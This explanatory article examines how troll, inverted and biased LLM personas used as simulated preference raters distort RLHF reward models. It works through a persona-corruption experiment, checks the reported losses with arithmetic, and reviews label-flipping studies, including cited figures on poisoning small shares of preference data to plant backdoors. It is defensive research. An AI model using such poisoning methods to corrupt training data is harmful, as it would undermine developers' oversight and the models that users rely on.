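# Troll and Biased Personas among Simulated Preference Raters: Effects on Learned Models and Methods of Detection

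## How simulated raters are built and how their ratings train a model

A simulated preference rater is a language model that plays a described person and judges how good an answer is, as that person would. Companies that build chatbots have long paid people for such judgments. They collect thousands of them, train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answers people like, and use its predictions to train the chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Simulated raters replace the paid people at the first step, so their mistakes affect every later step. Some mistakes are random, others are consistently biased in one direction, and a few raters may behave like trolls, deliberately giving good answers low ratings. The harm depends on how many raters make errors and what kind of errors they make.

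### From a written person to a training label

To have a simulated rater judge a chatbot's reply, such as instructions for getting red wine out of a wool jumper, a developer first needs a persona, a written description of the person the rater will play. A persona can be one line ("a retired chemistry teacher who knits") or a full profile. In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built 1,586 full profiles. They sampled facts about real people from US census survey files, added personality scores and core values, and had the language model GPT-4 fill in details such as lifestyle. GPT-4 also checked the profiles for contradictions, and the team dropped about 8.5% of configurations for that reason.

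Next, a language model receives the persona, the question and the answer in one prompt. The template in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) names the persona, gives a brief biography, and asks how much the persona likes the answer on a scale from 0 (terrible) to 10 (perfect). It provides no rubric and tells the rater to use its own taste. The model returns at most two short sentences of analysis and a whole-number score. If the chemistry teacher gives the stain answer an 8, that 8 becomes the training label for this question and answer.

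Developers must also decide how many personas rate each answer. Sprejer and colleagues used fourteen personas, ranging from a child to a chief executive. In their main set-up, one persona drawn at random scored each answer; in a variant, they averaged all fourteen scores. They used these scores as labels to train an aggregator, a small model that combines the scores of several judges. The judges are language models that follow fixed rubrics and play no persona. Other developers use persona labels to train a reward model that reads the answer itself.

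A label can also record which of two answers a rater prefers. Castricato and colleagues assigned these labels without having the simulated rater choose. GPT-4 answered each question without seeing a persona, then rewrote its answer to suit the persona, and the dataset records the rewrite as the preferred answer. When the team had a model play the persona and choose between the two, it picked the rewrite 96% of the time. Roughly 4% of the labels therefore contradict the persona's own choice, even without troll personas.

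The most obvious reason to use simulated raters is that they cost less. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, simulated human annotators with thirteen differently prompted models (none playing a persona) and paid $6 per 1,000 outputs, about a fiftieth of what crowdworkers cost. Ratings from a single GPT-4 prompt agreed with those of human annotators 65% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 66% of the time. Simulation also scales easily. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes a collection of 8.3 billion persona records, about one for every living person. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained a digital assistant on simulated people living through simulated weeks, partly because this requires no logs from real users.

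Simulated raters can also represent a variety of views. Castricato and colleagues argue that ordinary preference training targets one "representative" user and so reinforces majority opinion, whereas a developer with a pool of personas can choose whose views to include. *PRISM-X* (2026) calls such persona prompts standard in the literature, but how closely they match real raters varies. For example, in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), models given examples of one evaluator's past judgments did better than a generic judge in 50 of 64 set-ups for helpfulness and 43 of 64 for harmlessness.

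### Fitting scores and comparisons

With scores, developers usually fit by least squares: training adjusts the model until the squared differences between its predictions and the labels add up to as little as possible. The common yardstick is R², the share of the variance in the labels that the model explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the labels from their mean)

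A perfect model gets 1. A model that always predicts the mean gets 0, and a worse one goes negative.

Suppose a persona scores five answers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and a model predicts 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The squared errors are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which sum to 10. The labels' squared distances from their mean of 6 sum to 40, so R² is 1 − 10/40, or 0.75. Training on labels from over-generous raters might add two points to every prediction. The model would still rank the five answers correctly, but the squared errors would sum to 30 and R² would drop to 0.25.

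R² measures agreement with whatever labels the tester supplies, so a model that perfectly predicts a troll's ratings scores 1 on the troll's labels. A low R² may come from honest disagreement. If one honest persona rates an answer 9 and another rates it 3, a model that does not know which of them is rating can do no better than predict 6.

Comparisons need a different formula. The reward model assigns each answer a number r, and the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability:

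P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

It is still a normal baseline. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) trains one and reports pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher reward.

Suppose A is the numbered list about the jumper and B recommends boiling water and bleach, both of which ruin wool. If r(A) is 1.5 and r(B) is 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater picks A. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual picks more probable. If four out of five personas pick A, the difference that best fits this pair alone is ln(4/1), about 1.39, which corresponds to 80%. If one of those four picks B instead, the best-fitting difference falls to ln(3/2), about 0.41.

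A surprising label also changes the reward model more than an expected one. Each training step moves the difference in reward between A and B in proportion to the gap between the label and the predicted probability. If the model predicts a 73% chance that A is preferred, a vote for B lowers the difference with weight 0.73, while a vote for A raises it with weight only 0.27. Because the reward model computes r from the text, a change made for one answer also affects similar answers.

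The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so a rater who scores everything two points too high does not distort comparisons. In the example above, the same habit lowered the score-based model's R² by half a point. The effect of a rater's error therefore depends partly on whether the developer collects scores or comparisons.

### Four kinds of error

Suppose five personas all think the stain answer deserves an 8. One reports its opinion accurately, and the other four report theirs inaccurately, each in a different way. The table shows three scores from each persona for the numbered list and three for the same advice in plain prose.

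| Rater | Honest score | Reports on the list | Reports on the prose version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 8 | 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Random error | 8 | 6, 10, 8 | 9, 6, 9 |
| Systematic bias (two points low) | 8 | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 6 |
| Inverted | 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Targeted bias (against lists) | 8 | 3, 3, 3 | 8, 8, 8 |

The five raters' first reports average 5.0, three points below the honest score of 8. Asking each rater a thousand times would bring the random rater's average back to 8 and raise the panel's to 5.4, but further labels would not raise it more because they reduce only random error. Three of the other raters err in the same direction each time they see the same answer, but they differ in how the error varies between answers. A rater with a simple systematic bias shifts every score by the same amount. An inverted rater, the simplest model of a troll, reports 10 minus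 the honest score, so an 8 becomes a 2, a 3 becomes a 7, and a 5 stays the same. This rater's average over a mixed batch of answers can therefore look ordinary. A rater with a targeted bias is accurate unless the answer has a certain feature, here a numbered list.

The same division holds for comparisons. Random error flips some picks by chance. Dubois and colleagues randomly flipped 25% of their simulated preferences to imitate human inconsistency. At that rate, a true preference of 73% appears as about 62%. With enough labels, the right answer still wins at any flip rate below one half. An inverted rater flips every pick, so 73% becomes 27%, and more labels from that rater only make the wrong order look more certain.

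Some evidence suggests that persona raters differ from human judgments consistently rather than at random. In *Personas with Attitudes*, Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2024) had two small language models mark 571 social media posts as toxic or not, in the role of 1,000 different personas, and compared the marks with the majority view of human annotators. They then had the personas with the highest, middling and lowest agreement each mark the posts 30 more times, and the order of the personas barely changed. Majority votes of up to 100 personas also came no closer to the human labels as the panel grew. Marking toxicity differs from rating a chatbot's answers, and a persona that disagrees with the majority may simply hold another view. But if answer ratings behave the same way, developers should not count on persona errors cancelling out.

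### Bad raters and bad labels

The contamination rate can mean the share of raters who are corrupt or the share of labels that come from them, and the two can differ widely. If ten of 100 raters invert their ratings and everyone rates the same number of answers, those ten supply 10% of the labels. If the ten instead dislike numbered lists, and one answer in twenty contains a list, they still supply 10% of the labels, but only 0.5% of all labels are wrong. If the ten invert their ratings and rate five times as many answers as each of the others, they supply 36% of the labels.

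The effect of a bad persona also depends on how the developer combines ratings. If one persona in fourteen is bad and a single persona, drawn at random, scores each answer, the bad one corrupts about 7% of the labels and leaves the rest clean. If each label is instead the mean of all fourteen scores, the bad persona affects every label, but reporting 2 instead of 8 lowers the mean by only 0.43.

Published figures for data poisoning mostly count labels rather than raters. *SAFER* (2025), reviewing earlier attacks, cites one in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data planted a backdoor (harmful behaviour that a hidden trigger sets off), and others that manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the labels. In the training data of Castricato and colleagues, each persona supplies 100 of the 158,600 pairs, so 0.3% is all the pairs from fewer than five personas. The two cases are not directly comparable,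 because the attackers picked the most damaging labels from the whole dataset, while a bad persona can spoil only its own.

### How a bad persona gets into the pool

Careless persona descriptions are the best-documented way that troll and biased personas end up among simulated raters. Fröhling and colleagues took their personas from Persona Hub, a public collection whose makers had shown web texts to language models and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. Nobody checked the resulting personas one by one. The sample included groups, institutions and a Brazilian spider as well as people. "A tech-savvy supervillain" was among the 30 personas that agreed least with the human labels under one of the two models. Some teams do have people check personas. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025), human annotators assessed them for plausibility and offensiveness.

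A search for variety could have a similar result. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) evolve programs that spread personas across the full range of possible attitudes, including rare and extreme ones, because outliers often cause the failures in stress tests. They did not build these populations to rate training data, but a developer could use them for that and would then get the extreme personas too.

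Researchers have deliberately inserted bad personas to study them. In *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (2025), language models play trolls in artificial online discussions and reliably produce toxic speech, but they do not rate anything. Sprejer and colleagues replaced a growing share of their fourteen rater personas with biased versions. Faustino, a member of the team, had asked in an account of an earlier version whether one person's bad preferences could poison the model. Sabotage, in which an outsider adds a troll to the pool of raters a developer is using, remains hypothetical.

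A model may also play a well-described persona badly. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had language models play 800 fictional characters, from moral paragons to villains, and deducted points from a base of five for each lapse from the role. The average score fell from 3.21 for paragons to 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between flawed but good characters and selfish ones, and models often substituted crude aggression for cunning. In a broader test, *MatrAIx* reports that its agents correctly showed or withheld an assigned behaviour in 91.5% of 400 trials. Misplayed roles are therefore documented in acting and in simulated software use, but that they also occur in rating is only a plausible guess. If they do, a model that plays a troll badly may give fairly honest ratings.

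Finally, a persona may faithfully copy a real troll. *Synthia* (2025), which builds personas from social media posts, warns that they "reflect patterns present in the underlying data". In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) modelled agents on 1,186 real users of the platform X and had them answer the same political posts as those users. About 5% of the humans' replies were toxic. Agents given only a user's political leaning wrote few toxic replies, but toxicity appeared once the prompt included the user's biography and 30 past tweets, and Google's models exceeded the human rate. Nearly all the models tended to exceed the typical toxicity of the tweets they had been shown. These results show that agents can copy and even exaggerate hostile writing. The same agents might also give hostile ratings, but that is so far only a possibility, since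 a person can be abusive in an argument and still recognise a good answer to an unrelated question.

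## An experiment that corrupted a growing share of fourteen personas

Sprejer and colleagues directly tested how corrupted personas affect a model that learns from their ratings. They trained aggregators on scores from fourteen honest personas, then replaced a growing share of the personas with biased versions and retrained the aggregators. All the raters and judges were language models, so the results concern only simulated people.

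### Fourteen tastes and ten judges

The experiment used 2,000 questions and answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection of varied prompts with replies from language models. The tasks were in English and did not cover long documents, code or worked mathematics.

Each persona has a role and a few stated tastes. The professor values rigorous argument, the chief executive wants brevity and clear action items, the child (aged 8 to 12) likes fun explanations, and the novelist enjoys vivid description. The panel also includes a sceptic, a lawyer, a therapist and a privacy advocate. None of them is a troll, but their different tastes give them good reason to disagree. For example, a chatty reply about the wine stain might please the child and irritate the chief executive.

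Ten judges scored the same answers from 0 to 4, to one decimal place, each on a single quality: truthfulness, harmlessness, helpfulness, honesty, explanatory depth, instruction-following, clarity, conciseness, logical consistency or creativity. The rubrics are detailed; the truthfulness judge, for instance, can give at most 0.9 to an answer whose central claim is demonstrably false. An answer that recommends treating a wool jumper with boiling water and bleach would therefore score low on truthfulness, though it might score 3.8 for conciseness.

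An aggregator takes these ten numbers and predicts the persona's score from 0 to 10. It receives neither the text of the answer nor the name of the persona, so two answers with identical judge scores always get the same prediction, even if the novelist would rate them very differently.

### How the two aggregators work

The first aggregator is a generalized additive model (GAM). It gives each judge its own curve, reads a value off each curve, and adds up the results:

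prediction = constant + s₁(J₁) + s₂(J₂) + … + s₁₀(J₁₀)

Here J₁ is the first judge's score and s₁ is the curve for that judge. Suppose the constant is 6. The truthfulness curve might add 1.2 points for a score of 3.8 and subtract 2.5 points for a score of 0.5, while the conciseness curve adds 0.3 for any high score. If the other curves contribute nothing, a truthful and concise answer gets a total of 7.5 and the concise bleach answer gets 3.8. Plotting the ten curves shows what each judge contributes.

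Each curve is a spline, a smooth line that joins several simple pieces. Sprejer and colleagues allowed between five and ten pieces per judge and added a penalty for wiggly curves. When they searched for the best settings on UltraFeedback, fewer pieces and a heavier penalty worked better. Both make the curve too stiff to fit individual odd labels, which helps when some labels contain random errors.

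An additive model has one important restriction: the value of one judge's score cannot depend on another's. It cannot represent a persona who likes short answers only when they are true. The second aggregator, a small neural network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), can do so:

prediction = W₂ · ReLU(W₁J + b₁) + b₂

The network computes several weighted sums of the ten judge scores, each with its own weights and constant. ReLU replaces negative sums with zero, and a final weighted sum combines the results. An intermediate sum can be positive only when several judges' scores combine in the right way, so the network can learn, for example, that brevity matters more in a true answer. The team used between 32 and 128 intermediate sums, which gives 385 to 1,537 adjustable numbers, and stopped training after fifteen passes without improvement. Both aggregators minimise squared error, so the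 best prediction for either is the average score that the personas would give to answers with the same judge scores.

### Results with honest personas

With one randomly drawn persona rating each answer, the two aggregators reached R² of 0.575 and 0.578. The near tie suggests that combinations of qualities add little here, or that 2,000 answers are too few to learn them.

Training improved on simpler methods. The plain mean of the ten judges correlates at 0.62 with the mixed persona labels, so a linear fit to that mean would explain at most about 0.38 of their variance (0.62 squared). The same mean correlates at 0.89 with UltraFeedback's own ratings, which come from a single model and are more consistent.

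R² rose to 0.695 when the team averaged all fourteen personas' scores for each answer, and ranged from 0.442 to 0.693 when they used a single persona's scores throughout. A persona with a low R² may be honest but have tastes that the ten rubrics don't cover.

The results for mixed and averaged personas also give a rough estimate of the effect of honest disagreement. In both cases the aggregator is trained to predict the panel's average opinion. If it does this equally well in both, the ratio of the two R² values, 0.575/0.695 or about 0.83, is the share of the label variance that remains after averaging. The other 17% comes from which persona rated the answer. Honest disagreement therefore lowers R² by about 0.12 even when no raters are corrupted.

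The GAM relied most on the truthfulness and instruction-following judges and very little on the harmlessness judge. A section by Fernando Avalos in Faustino's account of the earlier version describes a similar pattern. The team varied one judge's score along its scale and averaged the model's predictions over the other judges' scores in the data. Predictions rose steadily with relevance, reasoning and style, but stayed flat or wavered with harmlessness, privacy and bias. One possible reason is that UltraFeedback contains few dangerous answers to learn from. An aggregator that barely uses the harmlessness score, even when trained on honest ratings, is poorly suited to studying a troll who praises dangerous advice.

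### Three ways to corrupt a persona

Sprejer and colleagues corrupted personas in three ways. The first shifts a persona's scores by up to 2 points. The second adds random noise of up to 3 points in either direction. The third squeezes the scores into the range from 2 to 8, which excludes both ends of the scale. Shifting and squeezing are systematic biases, while the noise is random error.

Noise did the least damage. R² stayed above 0.50 at 30% contamination. The systematic corruptions brought it below 0.40 at 50% contamination, and squeezing was the most harmful of the three. The team concluded that learned aggregators "remain vulnerable to systematic training data contamination" and that developers need to curate their preference data carefully.

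The caption of the figure that plots these results gives lower limits than the text, at 15% and 20%. On a panel of fourteen, 15% is about two personas, 20% about three, 30% about four and 50% seven. A developer who follows the caption would worry about a third bad persona, while one who follows the text might accept four noisy ones. Both accounts can be true if the caption marks where performance starts to fall and the text describes how far it has fallen later. But they are not interchangeable as safety limits, and neither implies a sharp threshold between safe and unsafe shares.

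### Why distorted judges do less harm

In a separate test, the team distorted the judges' scores instead of the personas' scores. They used five distortions at various strengths. Three compressed the scores towards the bottom, middle or top of the scale, and two moved all scores up or down. The plain mean of the judges' scores performed much worse under all five. The GAM, the neural network and an ordinary linear regression were stable under most of them, and the GAM was the most robust.

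Suppose the truthfulness judge becomes one point stricter, so that it gives the list of stain-removal tips 2.5 instead of 3.5, while the personas like the list as much as before. If an aggregator is trained on the new scores, its truthfulness curve will move one point to the left and its predictions will stay the same. The plain mean cannot adapt like this. If all ten judges became one point stricter, it would fall by one point, equivalent to 2.5 points on the personas' longer scale.

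The same correction works for any distortion that keeps different scores different and in the same order. If g is the distortion and s is the old curve, a new curve that first reverses g and then applies s gives exactly the old predictions. A linear regression can undo a shift by changing its constant, but it can't undo uneven stretching because it has no curves. This helps explain why the GAM did better. No aggregator can fully recover from a distortion that merges scores, as when a lenient judge turns both 3.5 and 3.9 into 4.0.

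The correction also depends on the aggregator comparing the distorted scores with sound labels during training. If a judge changes after training and nobody retrains the aggregator, the old curve will not fit the new scores.

A biased persona corrupts the labels, and the aggregator has no other standard to compare them with. If every persona adds 2 points, the aggregator raises its constant by 2 and fits the data as well as before. The training data would look the same if the answers were better and the personas unbiased. Faustino had expected something like this asymmetry. He suggested that a model could learn to treat a bad judge's high score as a low one, but he listed the effect of one person's bad preferences on the labels as a separate, open question.

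### Checking the losses by arithmetic

A short calculation shows how much damage each corruption should do. The estimates that follow are an independent check, not results from the paper.

Let f(x) be the prediction of an aggregator trained on honest labels, where x stands for the ten judge scores. Suppose corruption moves that prediction by δ(x). The squared error on an honest label y becomes

(y − f(x) − δ(x))² = (y − f(x))² − 2δ(x)(y − f(x)) + δ(x)²

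If the honest aggregator is well fitted, its errors average out to zero for answers with the same judge scores, so the middle term disappears on average. The mean squared error then grows by the average of δ², and R² falls by

E[δ²] / Var(y)

where E means "the average of" and Var(y) is the variance of the honest labels. The loss grows with the square of δ, so moving every prediction by 1 point costs four times as much as moving it by half a point.

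The earlier version of the project supplies an estimate of Var(y). In that run, eight personas played by Llama 3.1 405B scored 10,000 answers, and Faustino gives the mean squared error and R² for three models. Since R² equals 1 minus the mean squared error divided by Var(y), each pair of numbers implies a variance:

| Model | Mean squared error | R² | Implied Var(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 3.06 | 0.57 | 7.1 |
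| GAM | 3.11 | 0.56 | 7.1 |
| Plain mean of the judges | 5.36 | 0.24 | 7.1 |

A variance of 7.1 means a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. The fourteen-persona labels may vary somewhat more or less, but they are on the same scale and come from the same source of answers.

If half the personas add 2 points to every score, the average label rises by 1 point, and so does the prediction. R² falls by 1/7.1, or about 0.14, from 0.575 to about 0.43. If 30% of the personas are corrupted, the prediction rises by 0.6 points and R² falls by only 0.05.

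The simplest way to squeeze scores from the range 0 to 10 into the range 2 to 8 is to replace each score y with 2 + 0.6y. An 8 becomes 6.8, a 5 stays 5, and a 1 becomes 2.6. If half the personas do this, a prediction of 8 falls to 7.4 and a prediction of 5 does not change. The average loss depends on how far typical predictions are from 5, and therefore on the mean label. The table below gives the loss for mean labels of 6 and 7, using predictions with a variance of 4.1 (0.575 × 7.1).

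| Share of personas corrupted | Loss of R² from a 2-point shift | Loss from squeezing, mean label 6 | Loss from squeezing, mean label 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.01 | less than 0.01 | less than 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.02 | less than 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Random noise should hardly move the predictions, because positive and negative errors cancel, but it makes the curves a little less accurate. A common rule of thumb in regression is that the extra squared error equals the number of free parameters times the noise variance, divided by the number of training labels. Noise spread evenly between −3 and 3 has a variance of 3, so corrupting 30% of the labels adds 0.9 to the average variance. With 50 parameters and 1,600 training labels, the extra squared error is about 0.03, and R² falls by less than 0.01.

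Noise adds a small bias at the ends of the scale, similar to mild squeezing. A persona cannot report a rating above 10, so noise can only lower an honest 10, to an average of about 9.25.

For noise, the arithmetic predicts an R² above 0.50 at 30% contamination, which agrees with the paper. For the shift, the agreement is approximate. The calculation predicts about 0.43 at 50% contamination, whereas Sprejer and colleagues report values below 0.40. The same shift would bring R² below 0.40 if the label variance, Var(y), were below 5.7 rather than 7.1 (a standard deviation of 2.4 points instead of 2.7). On the other hand, "up to 2 points" suggests that some shifts were smaller, and a generous persona cannot raise a score above 10. Both would make the real loss smaller than the estimate.

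The table is also relevant to the 15% and 20% limits in the caption. For a shift, the predicted loss at those shares is 0.01 to 0.02, which would be hard to notice on a plot, and it grows smoothly at higher shares. Any limit depends on how much loss a developer will accept.

### The unexplained harm from squeezing

Squeezing does not explain the reported R² of below 0.40 with half the personas corrupted. It should lower R² by only 0.03 to 0.05, to about 0.53 to 0.55. Even if all fourteen personas squeezed their scores, R² should fall only to between 0.39 and 0.46.

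The estimate depends little on how a persona squeezes its scores. Whether it rescales them or cuts them off at 2 and 8, no score moves by more than 2 points, and scores near the middle move little or not at all. A persona that adds 2 points moves nearly every score by the full amount. Squeezing therefore cannot do more harm than a 2-point shift in one direction, whatever the mean label is.

The shifts may have been weaker than that. If each corrupted persona received its own shift, chosen at random between −2 and +2, the generous and harsh personas would largely cancel each other out. With seven corrupted personas, the typical loss would be less than 0.01, and squeezing would do more harm than shifting. This would explain the order of the results but not their size, since neither corruption would bring R² near 0.40.

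Corrupted test labels would make the results harder to explain. The calculation so far assumes that the team scored the aggregator against honest labels. If they had instead corrupted half of the test labels in the same way as half of the training labels, R² would be about 0.50 for the shift, between 0.52 and 0.54 for squeezing, and 0.47 for noise. Noise would be the worst of the three because no aggregator can predict it, but the paper reports that it was the mildest.

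A smaller label variance does not help either. It increases the loss from the shift. Most of the loss from squeezing comes from flattening the predictions, and that part stays at about 0.02 whatever the variance. With a mean label of 7, a loss of 0.175 would require a variance of about 1, with nearly all scores within a couple of points of each other.

Chance could account for part of the gap between the expected and reported R² values. The paper gives no error bars, but if the team tested on a fifth of the data, or 400 answers, R² would have a standard error of about 0.03. The gap is at least 0.13, roughly four times as large.

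Squeezing may also have affected more labels than the stated share, or changed the scores more than "2 to 8" suggests. The reported figure for half the panel is close to the calculated figure for the whole panel with a mean label of 7, though this may be a coincidence. The team has released its code, and a rerun that recorded how the predictions moved on average on honest test labels would show which of these explanations, if any, is right. Until the discrepancy is explained, developers should not rely on the finding that squeezing is the most harmful kind of bias.

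### What a fall in R² means for a chatbot

Even if the reported losses are correct, they may overstate the harm to a chatbot. Suppose half the personas squeeze their scores. An aggregator that would have predicted f now predicts 1 + 0.8f, so predictions of 4, 6 and 8 become 4.2, 5.8 and 7.4. The answers stay in the same order, as they would under a uniform shift, so a developer who uses the aggregator to choose between two answers would make the same choices as before.

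In some uses, the exact score matters more than the order. For example, a developer might discard all answers with a predicted score below 5, and a generous panel would let more answers through. But Sprejer and colleagues measured only R² and did not report how often the corrupted aggregator ranked two answers correctly. They acknowledge this gap and name ranking measures as future work. The corruptions they chose mostly change how personas use the scale, not which answers they prefer, and none of the personas was an inverted rater.

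The experiment also used no human ratings. The team warns of circularity, since language models supplied both the judges' scores and the labels. If the models share a bias toward, say, confident and well-organised prose, the aggregator will predict the personas' labels better than it would predict those of real people. That bias might also make a corrupted persona look more or less harmful than a corrupted human rater would be. The team suggests a small human study to check the scale, the ranking of answers and the worst failures.

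### Can one bad persona poison the model?

In July 2025, three months before the paper, Faustino asked several questions about bad raters, including whether a model trained on a single person's scores can learn that person's preferences. The single-persona results show that it can, but with an R² from 0.442 to 0.693. He also asked whether the model would adopt or resist a person's bad preferences. None of the paper's personas has bad preferences in this sense, though an aggregator trained only on one person's labels would have no other labels to offset that person's preferences.

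The experiment shows whether one bad persona among several could poison the model, but only for mild biases. One persona in fourteen is a contamination rate of 7%, well below both limits in the caption. If that persona adds 2 points to every score, the average label rises by 0.14 points and R² falls by about 0.003.

The same arithmetic limits the harm that a worse-behaved persona could do. Scores run from 0 to 10, so a persona that rates one answer in fourteen can move the average label by at most 10/14, or 0.71 points, whatever it reports. The largest possible loss of R² is then about 0.07. Both limits assume that the persona rates a random share of every kind of answer and that the aggregator has enough data to learn the average. One persona could have more influence on rare kinds of answer. If only five answers in the data give dangerous medical advice, one persona could by chance rate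 two or three of them, and its scores would then determine around half of what the aggregator learns about such advice.

The paper does not offer a way to find the bad persona. A researcher on the project later requested about $1,800 in travel money in Manifund's *interpretable multi llm judge system for alignment evaluation*, which still lists benchmarking against human labels and detecting judge bias and preference drift as future work.

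Simple checks on the mean and spread of each persona's scores might have detected much of the corruption in this experiment. With 2,000 answers and fourteen personas, each persona rates about 143 answers. Its mean score has a standard error of about 0.22 points, so a 2-point shift would stand out. Squeezing would reduce the spread of a persona's scores from about 2.7 points to 1.6, and noise would increase it to about 3.2. But these checks would also flag honest personas with unusual scores. A professor who thinks most answers are sloppy could have the same mean as a corrupted persona that deducts 2 points from everything.

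## What inverted raters and narrowly biased raters do to a preference model

The corrupted personas in the experiment by Sprejer and colleagues shifted, squeezed or blurred their scores. None reversed its judgments or misrated only one kind of answer. Simple algebra predicts that inverted raters would weaken a model's preferences but leave the order of the answers intact as long as these raters are a minority. It also predicts that even a few raters with a targeted bias could reverse the order of some answers.

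### Inverted raters weaken every preference

Suppose a share ε of the raters are inverted and everyone rates a random selection of pairs. If honest raters pick answer A with probability p, inverted raters pick it with probability 1 − p. The chance that a label favours A is then

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). Inverted raters multiply A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2ε, so the lead shrinks but keeps its sign while ε is below 0.5. At 0.5 every pair looks like a tie, and above 0.5 the model learns the reverse order.

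Scores from 0 to 10 behave in the same way. For an answer with an honest score of m, the average label, and with it the prediction, becomes

m′ = (1 − ε)m + ε(10 − m) = m − 2ε(m − 5)

The table shows results for a pair in which 80% of honest raters prefer A, and for two answers with honest scores of 8 and 3. The reward difference is the Bradley-Terry model's best fit to the pair. The fourth column gives the number of comparisons needed for A's expected share of the picks to be two standard errors above one half.

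| Share of inverted raters | Labels for A | Reward difference | Comparisons needed | Honest 8 becomes | Honest 3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.39 | about 7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 74% | 1.05 | about 13 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 0.75 | about 27 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.3 | 62% | 0.49 | about 65 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.4 | 56% | 0.24 | about 274 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | no number is enough | 5.0 | 5.0 |

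At ε = 0.2, the score formula becomes 2 + 0.6m, the same formula that results when every persona on the panel compresses its scores into the range from 2 to 8. So three inverted personas out of fourteen would lower an aggregator's R² by about as much as having all fourteen compress their scores this way.

The algebra assumes that inverted raters have the same mix of tastes as everyone else, which may not be true in a small panel. For example, an inverted child persona reverses the child's tastes, so its vote matches the majority on answers where the child disagreed with the other thirteen personas.

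*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) uses the same formula to estimate a flip rate from comparisons, and notes that this works only for rates below one half. This is because a reward r with a flip rate of ε predicts the same labels as the opposite reward, −r, with a flip rate of 1 − ε. A developer who has only the comparisons must therefore assume that most raters are honest, because the data would look the same if most of them were trolls and the good answers were bad.

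### What is lost although the ranking holds

The first effect of inverted raters is to shrink the difference between strong and slight preferences. Suppose 99% of honest raters prefer the list of stain-removal tips to the boiling water and bleach, and 55% prefer the list to the same tips in prose. The best-fitting reward differences are 4.60 and 0.20, a ratio of 23. With 20% inverted raters, the two majorities become 79% and 53%, the reward differences fall to 1.35 and 0.12, and the ratio drops to about 11. If a fraction ε of raters are inverted, no majority can exceed 1 − ε, however bad the worse answer is. A chatbot trained on these rewards still learns that bleach is worse, but has a much weaker incentive to avoid it.

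Inverted raters also increase the number of comparisons needed to detect a lead. This number is inversely proportional to the square of the lead, so it grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)². Detecting the lead takes 2.8 times as many labels at ε = 0.2 as at ε = 0, and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. (The table shows a steeper rise because picks also vary more when the split is nearly even.) *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) derives the same growth rate for language models trained on randomly flipped preferences. The proof assumes that the model's internal representations of the two kinds of example form two clusters. Training needs more labels when the clusters are looser, and the expected error is one half at ε = 0.5.

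Im and Li then trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements that match or contradict a trait, with flip rates from 0 to 50%. The labels come from the dataset's design, not from people or personas rating answers. The model's representations of the two kinds of statement were closer together for one trait, a desire to remove safety precautions, than for another, and accuracy fell at a lower flip rate. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the statements better for both traits and was the most robust to flipped labels, while a smaller model was the least robust. A share of inverted raters that is harmless for one kind of question may therefore reduce accuracy on another.

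### Experiments that reversed labels at random

No published experiment seems to have trained a reward model on ratings from inverted personas. Experiments with randomly flipped labels are a close substitute. If each label has the same probability ε of coming from an inverted rater, and training ignores who gave it, the dataset has the same statistics as one in which each label is flipped at random with probability ε.

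In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public preference datasets. Some had human labels, and one, UltraFeedback, had labels from GPT-4. The researchers trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters and concluded that performance holds until 30% to 40% of the labels are wrong. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy.

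That conclusion is generous. A reward model that scores 70% when trained on clean labels and retains 89% of that accuracy scores about 62%. Because guessing scores 50%, the model has lost nearly 40% of its advantage over guessing.

As the algebra predicts, Shen and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities clustered closer to 0.5 as they flipped more labels. On UltraFeedback this even improved calibration, because the model trained on clean labels had been overconfident. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.183 with clean labels to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped.

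Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped up to half of the labels in HH-RLHF, a collection of 160,800 human comparisons of chatbot replies, and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the results. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but its choices differed on 11% of test pairs from those of the same model trained on the original labels. Its accuracy was still above 61% with 30% swapped, and no better than chance with 50%. The average reward margin, the difference in reward between the better and the worse answer, had already halved at 16% swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger.

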